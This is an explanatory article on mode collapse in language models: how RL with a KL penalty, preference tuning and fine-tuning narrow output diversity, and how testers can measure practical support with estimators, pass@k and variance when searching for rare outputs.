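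Eshra and colleagues measured repetition within a single output, which is a different fault from mode collapse. A collapsed model can write a fluent story with no repeated phrases, then write almost the same story the next time.

Mode collapse can occur in a single model, unlike the similarly named model collapse. In model collapse, models trained on text that earlier models generated get worse, and each generation loses more of the rare patterns in the original data.

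Finally, a model should give the same answer every time if only one answer is right. Banayeeanzade and colleagues allow for this in their measure of diversity. They consider only the valid answers, compute the entropy H of the model's probabilities over them, and divide e^H, the effective number of answers, by the number of valid answers. If a model names all 50 US states equally often, e^H is 50 and the diversity is 1. If it always names California, e^H is 1 and the diversity is 0.02. If it names California half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 49 states, e^H is 14 and the diversity is 0.28. For a question with one valid answer, the diversity is always 1, so repeating that answer doesn't lower the score.

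### Rewards and the penalty for change

Developers first pretrain a chatbot on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, preference tuning makes it more likely to give answers that people or a judge model prefer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results, such as correct solutions to math problems. The stages after pretraining are called post-training, and researchers have proposed causes of mode collapse at each of them.

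The best-understood cause comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer y, receives a reward R(y), and shifts probability towards answers with high rewards. To stop it drifting into nonsense, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as its distribution π moves away from that of a reference model, π_ref, often the same model before this stage. Training then maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

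The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to be the same for every answer, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The optimum splits the probability 73% to 27% at β = 1, and 99.995% to 0.005% at β = 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the two answers are jokes, a chatbot trained to this optimum will in practice never tell the lower-rated one.

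*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the model cannot collapse if the reference model gives every answer some probability, because the optimum then does too. This shows only that no answer's probability falls to zero. An answer can still be too rare to show up in practice. With a probability of 0.005%, it has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 25 samples.

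The formula has a different consequence when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they usually do in mathematics. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution 30% of the time, a rare correct one 2% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 68%. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β = 0.1, the optimum gives the common solution 93.7% of the time and the rare one 6.2%. Nearly all the errors are gone, but the common solution is still 15 times as likely as the rare one, just as it was in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this ratio stays the same whatever the value of β.

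Their remedy is to add a bonus of β times the logarithm of that ratio to the reward for the rare solution. In the example, the bonus is 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27, which makes both solutions equally likely at the optimum. They report that the method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

### Does the type of penalty matter?

The penalty above is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the outputs of the model in training. The forward version averages over the reference model's outputs, so it heavily penalizes abandoning answers that the reference model gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with the reverse version led to a single style of solution, while the forward version led to several and improved success rates at one attempt and at k attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the type of divergence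 matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, because the optimum can have one peak or several under either type.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the reverse version, but for cases where the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a flexible model at the optimum, and they accept that the reverse version favours a single peak in less flexible models. The disagreement is therefore partly about how close real training comes to the ideal case.

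*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. The example with two correct solutions shows how this could work. If each solution is a single choice with its own logit, the basic training step changes that logit in proportion to the solution's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward is 0.32, so the common solution's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.68, or 0.204, and the rare one's by 0.02 × 0.68, or 0.014, before both are scaled by the same step size. The common solution's lead grows even though both are correct. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which cancels the effect of the common solution's higher probability.

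### A preference for familiar text

Human raters may also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so their ratings reward typical answers. Their model of the reward is

r(y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y)

plus noise, where α is the strength of the bias. To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more likely more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

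Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose a base model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the split becomes 94% to 6%.

That example probably exaggerates the effect. The estimate of α uses log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figures are averages, an α of 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 for a 100-token answer, and the power falls from 6.7 to 1.06. The paired answers were also matched only on correctness ratings, so raters may have preferred the likelier answer because it was clearer, and not purely because it was familiar. The result is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but it does not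 show how much of the collapse in real chatbots this preference causes.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Mode collapse can begin during supervised fine-tuning, before anyone collects preferences. Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises −log p for each token of an example answer, where p is the probability that the model gives that token. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training takes probability away from every alternative, including good answers that are not in the data.

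Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety to two processes: the model learns the dominant patterns in the fine-tuning data while neglecting infrequent ones, and it forgets part of what it learned in pretraining. They report that variety narrowed after supervised fine-tuning across multiple models and benchmarks. Three of the models they tested had only been pretrained beforehand, which lets them separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

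To counter the neglect of infrequent patterns, Klypa and Cherednichenko give more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly. At one typical setting, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets about 42 times the weight of a token with a probability of 0.9. They also reduce the pressure on the model to become certain. They report that the combined method increases variety while keeping the quality of answers high.

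### Losses at each training stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured the losses stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They compared three lines of models trained from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. They removed any written reasoning and measured the average distance in meaning between the final answers, using a model that converts sentences to vectors.

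The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised fine-tuning, which used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct was fine-tuned from the Think model that had already lost 62%, and training on examples from more sources reduced that loss to 38%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the range of sources, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, including whether they contained reasoning. An experiment that changed only the number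 of source models would test this explanation more directly.

RL-Zero's figure was 93% even though its training had no KL penalty, probably partly because that training was far from complete. RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The formula for the optimum describes the result of training to completion, but real training can stop much earlier. Instruct's reinforcement learning also had no KL penalty, and that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. The growing lead of common solutions described above could produce such a loss.

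Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. To separate this part, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, it was less than 10%, so the training had mainly removed errors.

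When a model's correct answers become less diverse, sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy less. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model prevented from writing out its reasoning both solved about 49% in one attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7.

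### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

Raising the temperature often fails to fix mode collapse, even when the collapsed model still gives other good answers some probability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 language models to find out why. They identified two faults in the models' probabilities but left to future work how pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning contribute to them.

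The first fault is that the probabilities fall too steeply from one valid token to the next. Suppose the valid tokens at some point in an answer are the model's ten most likely, and each token in its ranking has 63% of the probability of the one before. The ten valid tokens then hold 99% of the probability, but the first has 37%, and the effective number of choices is 5.6 out of a possible ten. Over ten such positions the losses multiply, so about 90% of answers are valid, but their diversity is 0.56¹⁰, or roughly 0.3%, of the maximum.

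Doubling the temperature raises diversity to about 15%, but it also moves probability to thousands of lower-ranked invalid tokens, which leaves only 35% of complete answers valid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under this model of steadily falling probabilities, as the required validity approaches 100%, each position that offers a choice cuts diversity by at least half.

The second fault is that valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, so no cut-off can separate them. In one test, the researchers had Qwen3.5-35B write a short story beginning with "In", forced it to continue with tokens from different ranks, and had a judge model score the results out of 10. The token at rank 201 led to a story set in "Obsidian City", which scored 10. The token at rank 208 produced the non-word "Ineeded" and scored 7. The token at rank 35,007 led to a story about Darth Vader's castle, which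 also scored 10. The judge matched human labels on 81% of 100 outputs, so some labels are probably wrong.

The second fault does not appear on every task. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, the researchers gave the sampling method the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. Keeping that many top-ranked tokens and adjusting the temperature gave perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones but had distributed probability very unevenly among the valid ones.

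Some tasks call for uneven probabilities. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A measure of diversity alone would be higher for this than for the correct behavior, because the model's flips vary much more than they should. The right comparison is with the distribution the task requires.

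The best method that Arabi and colleagues tried without retraining removed only 19% of the error across their tests. Their own method samples outcomes in groups and rewards each one according to whether it is too rare or too common among the other samples in its group. This reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%. They did not compare training stages in their main experiments, but they cite two earlier studies in which post-training moved models further from the stated distribution.

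### Can a collapsed model still give varied answers?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training causes the loss of variety and that changes made when the model is used cannot solve it alone. Their main evidence is that stopping Think models from writing out their reasoning restored variety on almost no tasks. That shows the reasoning format is not the cause, but it leaves other changes to the prompt untested.

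*Verbalized Sampling* describes one such change, asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. In one example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun about a coffee that "got mugged", while one request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different jokes. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Evidently, the missing answers were still probable enough for a different request to produce them. However, the five jokes would not count as independent samples in a worst-of-k test, because the model writes each one after seeing the earlier ones.

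Large-scale sampling gives similar evidence without a special prompt. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and finds that even collapsed models sometimes write novel ones. On especially rare or unusual prompts, their diversity approached that of human writers. The paper calls the models lazy because they can produce varied poems but seldom do. This ability matters to a safety tester looking for rare outputs, though it hardly matters to a user who asks for one poem.

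### Variety of form and variety of meaning

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) finds that preference tuning reduces variety of form, such as wording and sentence structure, but can increase variety of meaning among good answers. In an invented example, a base model writes 16 stories, of which 4 are good, each with a different plot. After tuning, 15 of the 16 are good, but they have only 6 different plots among them. The tuned model's stories are more alike, but a reader gets 6 good plots instead of 4.

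Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. On a creative writing task, the final models told similar stories in varied words. Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. The wording score counts distinct sequences of words, so a base model that repeats itself within a story could score low even if its stories differ from each other. The meaning score is the average distance between all the answers, so a base model that wanders off the subject could score high. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor. Some of the lost variety therefore probably had no value to readers.

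The evidence is clearer where answers can be checked. On GSM8K it goes against Shypula and colleagues, because training produced more correct answers without making them more varied in meaning. The base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, with the equivalent of 1.7 distinct solutions among them. Think and Instruct got many more right (about 15 for Think), but their correct answers contained the equivalent of only 1.3 to 1.6 distinct solutions. On HumanEval, however, correct programs stayed almost as varied in meaning after training.

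Neither result settles the question for creative writing, where variety matters most and no answer key can separate good stories from bad. To compare the models fairly, a tester would have to rate the stories for quality first, then count the distinct plots among each model's good stories.

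## Support: counting the different outputs a model gives

Before counting a model's distinct outputs, a tester has to decide which outputs to include. Counting every text the model could possibly write can't detect mode collapse, because that number never shrinks. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text that the generation rules allow also has a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). A chatbot that nearly always tells the same joke therefore has the same number of possible outputs as the base model it came from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

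This full set is the strict support. Practical support leaves out outputs that are too rare to matter, so it needs a sample size or a probability cut-off. A tester can count the distinct outputs in k samples, or count those with a probability of at least, for example, one in 1,000. Drawing k samples works like an approximate cut-off at 1/k. An output with a probability of 1/k has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once. An output ten times as likely is almost certain to appear, and one a tenth as likely has about a 10% chance.

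### What truncation hides

Top-p and top-k sampling both shrink the strict support, because they set the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

With top-p at 0.9, each step can discard nearly 10% of the probability, and the losses build up over a text. Suppose the average step discards 5%. Without truncation, about 64% of the model's 20-token texts and more than 99% of its 100-token texts would contain at least one of the discarded tokens. None of those texts can appear in a test at top-p 0.9. Many differ only in a harmless choice of word from texts that can appear, so the test loses a much smaller share of meanings, though the tester cannot tell from the samples how much smaller.

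If a test at top-p 0.9 finds no toxic outputs, it bounds the harm rate only for users with the same setting. The samples contain no information about text outside the cut-off, which the model can produce when run without truncation. The 2020 RealToxicityPrompts results have this limitation because Gehman and colleagues sampled GPT-2 at top-p 0.9.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how toxicity changes with p in *Leashing the Inner Demons*. They had GPT-2 Large and CTRL continue 5,000 story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", for up to 200 tokens. Average toxicity did not rise until p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. They concluded that toxic tokens are more likely to be in the last 10% of the distribution for GPT-2 and the last 20% for CTRL.

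With the 5,000 most toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the trend reversed. After a toxic opening, toxic words are among the most likely continuations, so truncation keeps them and discards milder alternatives. A low p can therefore make a model look safer on ordinary prompts and more toxic on toxic ones. These results are averages for old models, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how truncation affects the worst of several samples.

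### Five measures from 25 samples

Suppose a model answers the same question 25 times. One answer appears 20 times, another twice, and three others once each. The table gives five measures of support for this sample.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What happens as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | Count them | 5 | Rises or stays level |
| Effective number, from entropy | e^H | 2.2 | Usually rises, then settles |
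| Effective number, inverse Simpson | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.5 | Usually rises, then settles |
| Unseen mass, Good–Turing | Answers seen once ÷ samples | 0.12 | Tends to fall |
| Estimated total, Chao1 | Distinct + (seen once)² ÷ (2 × seen twice) | 9.5 | Tends to rise, then settles |

Here pᵢ is the share of the samples with answer i, and H is the entropy of those shares.

The number of distinct answers depends heavily on k, so two counts are comparable only at the same k. The expected number comes from applying the at-least-one formula to each possible answer and adding the results, which gives the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, where pᵢ is now the true probability of answer i. A tester with more than k samples can estimate the count at k with the pass@k estimator, treating each answer in turn as the "hit". In the example, a random 10 of the 25 samples contain 2.85 distinct answers on average.

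The effective number is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same concentration. The inverse Simpson version is 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the probability that two random draws match, 0.65 here. It gives rare answers less weight than the entropy version in the last section, so it is lower. The true effective number does not depend on k, but an estimate from k samples can't exceed k, so for a model with 1,000 equally likely answers, the estimate from 25 samples is at most 25.

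Good–Turing estimates the probability that the next answer will be new as the fraction of samples whose answer appeared only once. The reasoning is that any of the samples could have come last, and its answer would then have been new only if no other sample had the same one. That is true of 3 of the 25 samples, so the estimate is 3/25, or 0.12. With so few samples, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.09.

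Chao1 estimates how many answers exist in total, including those that have not appeared. Suppose an answer's expected count in the sample is λ. Its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are roughly e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. When a tester adds these up over all answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(expected number seen once)² ≤ (expected number never seen) × 2 × (expected number seen twice)

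The number of missing answers is therefore at least the square of the number seen once, divided by double the number seen twice. In the example, that is 9/2, or 4.5 missing answers, which added to the 5 observed gives an estimated total of 9.5. Chao1 estimates a lower limit, and it is unstable in small samples. If a 26th sample repeated one of the three answers seen once, the estimated total would fall to 6, and if it gave a new answer, the total would rise to 14.

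The unseen mass also matters when testing for harm. If all five observed answers are harmless, any harmful answer must be among those not yet seen, so the harm rate cannot exceed the true unseen mass. This holds only if the tester never groups a harmful answer with a harmless one. An estimate of zero does not prove that the model is safe. If all 25 samples gave the same answer, Good–Turing would put the unseen mass at 0, but other answers with a combined probability of up to 11% could plausibly have failed to appear.

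### Estimating support from duplicates

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about 50%, even though there are 365 possible days. The birthday test, devised for image generators, reverses this calculation. If a batch of s samples has an even chance of containing a duplicate, and all outputs are equally likely, the model has about 0.72s² possible outputs. An even chance of a duplicate among 400 images would suggest roughly 115,000 possible images. The test suits images because a person can recognise two nearly identical faces without a list of the faces a model can make.

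Real outputs are rarely equally likely, and then the test measures something narrower. The share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of Σpᵢ², so its inverse estimates Simpson's effective number. In the example, 191 of the 300 possible pairs match, which gives an effective number of 1.6. (The table's figure of 1.5 is slightly lower because it also pairs each sample with itself.)

The test can therefore miss many rare answers when one answer is very common. If a model gives one answer half the time and spreads the rest evenly over a million others, two draws match a quarter of the time and the test estimates the support as 4. To learn about the rare answers, a tester can exclude the common one and look for duplicates among the remaining samples.

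### Which answers count as different

All of these measures require a rule for when two outputs are the same. With long texts, exact matching fails because almost every sample is unique. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability mass is then at or near 1, and Chao1 divides by zero if no output appears exactly twice. So the tester has to group outputs that differ only superficially.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two outputs as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same output. Their benchmark has 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 100 they wrote themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa".

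To apply the rule automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier takes a model's samples one at a time, compares each with a random member of every existing group, and puts it in the first group that matches. If none matches, the sample starts a new group. The score is the number of groups in 10 samples at temperature 1.

A second score, utility, combines variety with quality. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10 by predicting how much people will like it. Repeats score zero, and each successive sample has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, because a user may stop asking for more answers. The first sample has a weight of 0.22, so a model that repeated one perfect answer would score 2.2 out of 10. The table shows results for 9 of the 20 models tested.

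| Model | Distinct answers in 10 samples | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest models gave the most varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, so many of its extra answers must have been poor. Larger models in a family were often less varied, but the 70B and 405B Llama models were an exception.

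GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023 in all five sample replies, though it worded each reply differently. When eight of the researchers answered the same question, each named a different car. A user may want the same recommendation every time. Zhang and colleagues compare the model with a group of people, and they acknowledge that one person would also repeat the same car if asked again.

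The classifier's mistakes probably narrow the range of scores. The main text gives its accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79%, and the appendix gives 71%. If it were wrong in 20% of comparisons, independently and in both directions, ten different answers would form only about 5.5 groups on average, because each new answer has several chances of a false match. Ten equivalent answers would form about 2. Since the published scores run from 1.76 to 6.74, the error rate must be below 20% for at least some models. The ranking of models with very different scores is probably sound, but a gap such as the one between GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B means little.

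A toxicity tester would also need a different rule for deciding when two outputs are equivalent, because under NoveltyBench's definition two stories with the same plot are equivalent even if one of them contains a slur.

### Results from 2026

The models in the NoveltyBench table date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models also repeat themselves. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave models a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest score, yet 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar". None of the word-association tests they tried significantly predicted how varied a model's answers would be across repeated samples, so measuring the variety within one output can't replace drawing several.

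Schapiro and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to give less varied answers. The correlation between score and diversity was weaker on NoveltyBench (−0.32) than on Hivemind (−0.59), a benchmark that measures the average distance in meaning between answers.

A model's NoveltyBench score can also change without retraining. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), having models reason in a language other than English raised the distinct-answer score by an average of 5.3 to 7.7 points. Hebrew, Norwegian and Occitan gave more variety than Malay or Chinese. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that NoveltyBench prompts are simple and often lead to short outputs with little room for variation. A low score on prompts about dice rolls and capital cities may therefore not predict how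 much a model's long stories resemble each other.

### Best-of-k as a test of lost support

When answers can be marked right or wrong, a tester can check for lost support without grouping outputs. If a model solved a problem at least once in 256 attempts before training but not once in 256 attempts afterward, correct solutions have dropped out of its practical support at that sample size.

This can happen while the average improves. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 10% to 0%, pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

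Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that pass@1 improved during supervised fine-tuning while pass@k fell rapidly, and that reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. They attribute the fall to models converging on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the experiment behind that finding was too narrow, since it used one model with half a billion parameters and one set of school mathematics problems. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as it trains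 on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held out for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve a test problem on one attempt, but with 256 attempts at each problem it solves about 43 fewer problems. The gap at 256 attempts grows with training. At 150 steps it is under one percentage point, and models trained with three of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems.

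On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base model. This must be true in the strict sense, because the base model gives every text some probability. But they make a stronger claim, that the base model was reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They support it by showing that the base model gives these solutions high probability, but they checked this on only two problems.

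### Can longer training add solutions?

The developers of ProRL, a method that prolongs reinforcement learning, take the opposite view. According to Wu and colleagues, they argue that models lose support only in areas, such as mathematics, where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend what a model can do elsewhere. Four people worked on both ProRL and *The Invisible Leash?*.

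Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the same questions to models before and after training. They sorted the questions by whether both versions, only one or neither ever solved them. For most comparisons they drew between 1,024 and 8,192 samples per question, but for OLMo they drew only 256.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
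| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of both are luck. A question with a success rate near one in 8,192 can be counted as a gain or a loss even when that rate hasn't changed. Luck alone would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average, so it cannot plausibly explain ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains. For Phi-4, however, luck would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 about a third of the time. For OLMo, the corresponding probability is about one in seven.

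A model may also still be able to solve a question counted as lost. With no successes in 8,192 samples, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.037%. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, as in the tests by Yue and colleagues, so solutions that need a token outside the top-p cut-off could not appear. Training that makes a model more certain can push more tokens past that cut-off. Yue and colleagues checked part of this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

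ProRL did better on some puzzles. In one test, the model had to colour the points of a 20-point graph so that no two connected points matched. With one attempt per puzzle, the base model solved none and ProRL solved 88%. With 4,096 attempts, the base model reached 90%, so it could already produce most of the solutions, but very rarely. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL still led at the maximum of 16,384 attempts per question, solving 49% to the base model's 35%. But on a leg-counting task, ProRL rose from 28% with one attempt to 30% with two and then stayed there, while the base model rose from 4% with one attempt to 40% with 1,024.

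Formatting can make such gains look larger than they are. ProRL had trained on data from the same collection of puzzles and usually followed the required format. The base model often made formatting mistakes, and might give a correct palindrome with spaces between the letters. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before scoring them, so their results are not comparable with ProRL's original scores.

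Their comparison of training methods complicates Dang and colleagues' account. When both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same data, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 41% with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for the fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning may widen support when the examples contain solutions new to the model. That would fit another result from Yue and colleagues, in which a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every k.

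### Lucky answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenges the use of pass@k, which counts a correct final answer as a success even if the reasoning is wrong. When the paper requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, reinforcement learning improves the results at every k.

The objection is serious for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would hit the right answer at least once in 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Models do not guess at random, but a model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to reach the right one by luck. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers in 32 samples per AIME24 question. It corresponds to about 8.6 equally likely answers for ProRL's base model and 3.5 for ProRL. Some of the base model's advantage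 at large k may therefore come from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On the school mathematics set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the base model's successes were mostly luck.

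Programming tests are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass all its test cases by chance. On one set of 323 programming problems, an earlier version of ProRL failed to solve 21 that its base model could solve, and solved 10 that its base model could not. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow practical support even where guessing plays little part. But the boxnet result suggests that it can also add solutions that thousands of samples from the base model would miss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that such additions are hard to achieve because a model gets no reward to learn from on a problem it never solves in training. If the model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

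A safety tester can sort prompts the same way, using harmful outputs instead of correct ones. The at-least-one rate alone does not show whether training has removed harm from some prompts and introduced it on others. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model solved 12 of 50 language questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 questions were solved both times. If the correct answers had been harmful ones, the at-least-one rate would have stayed at 24% while two previously clean prompts began to produce harm.

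## Standard deviation, and reading it with the maximum and the support

Training can change how widely a model's toxicity scores spread without changing their average. The standard deviation measures this spread. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Scores vary between prompts, because some elicit more toxic answers than others, and also between samples from the same prompt.

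Suppose a test has two prompts with four outputs each. The first prompt's outputs score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second's score 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. Within each prompt, every score is 0.1 from the prompt's average, so the variance is 0.01. The two averages, 0.2 and 0.6, are each 0.2 from the overall mean, so the variance between prompts is 0.04. The variance of all eight scores is 0.05. Statisticians call this the law of total variance:

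total variance = average within-prompt variance + between-prompt variance

Only the variances add up. The standard deviations here are 0.1 within prompts, 0.2 between prompts and 0.22 in total.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this split to tests of language models. If a tester draws k samples for each of N prompts, the variance of the average score is the between-prompt variance plus 1/k of the within-prompt variance, all divided by N. With 100 prompts and the variances above, going from 1 sample per prompt to 25 lowers the standard error of the mean from 0.022 to 0.020. When prompts differ this much, repeated sampling makes the average only slightly more precise, so the main reason to do it is to see the tail.

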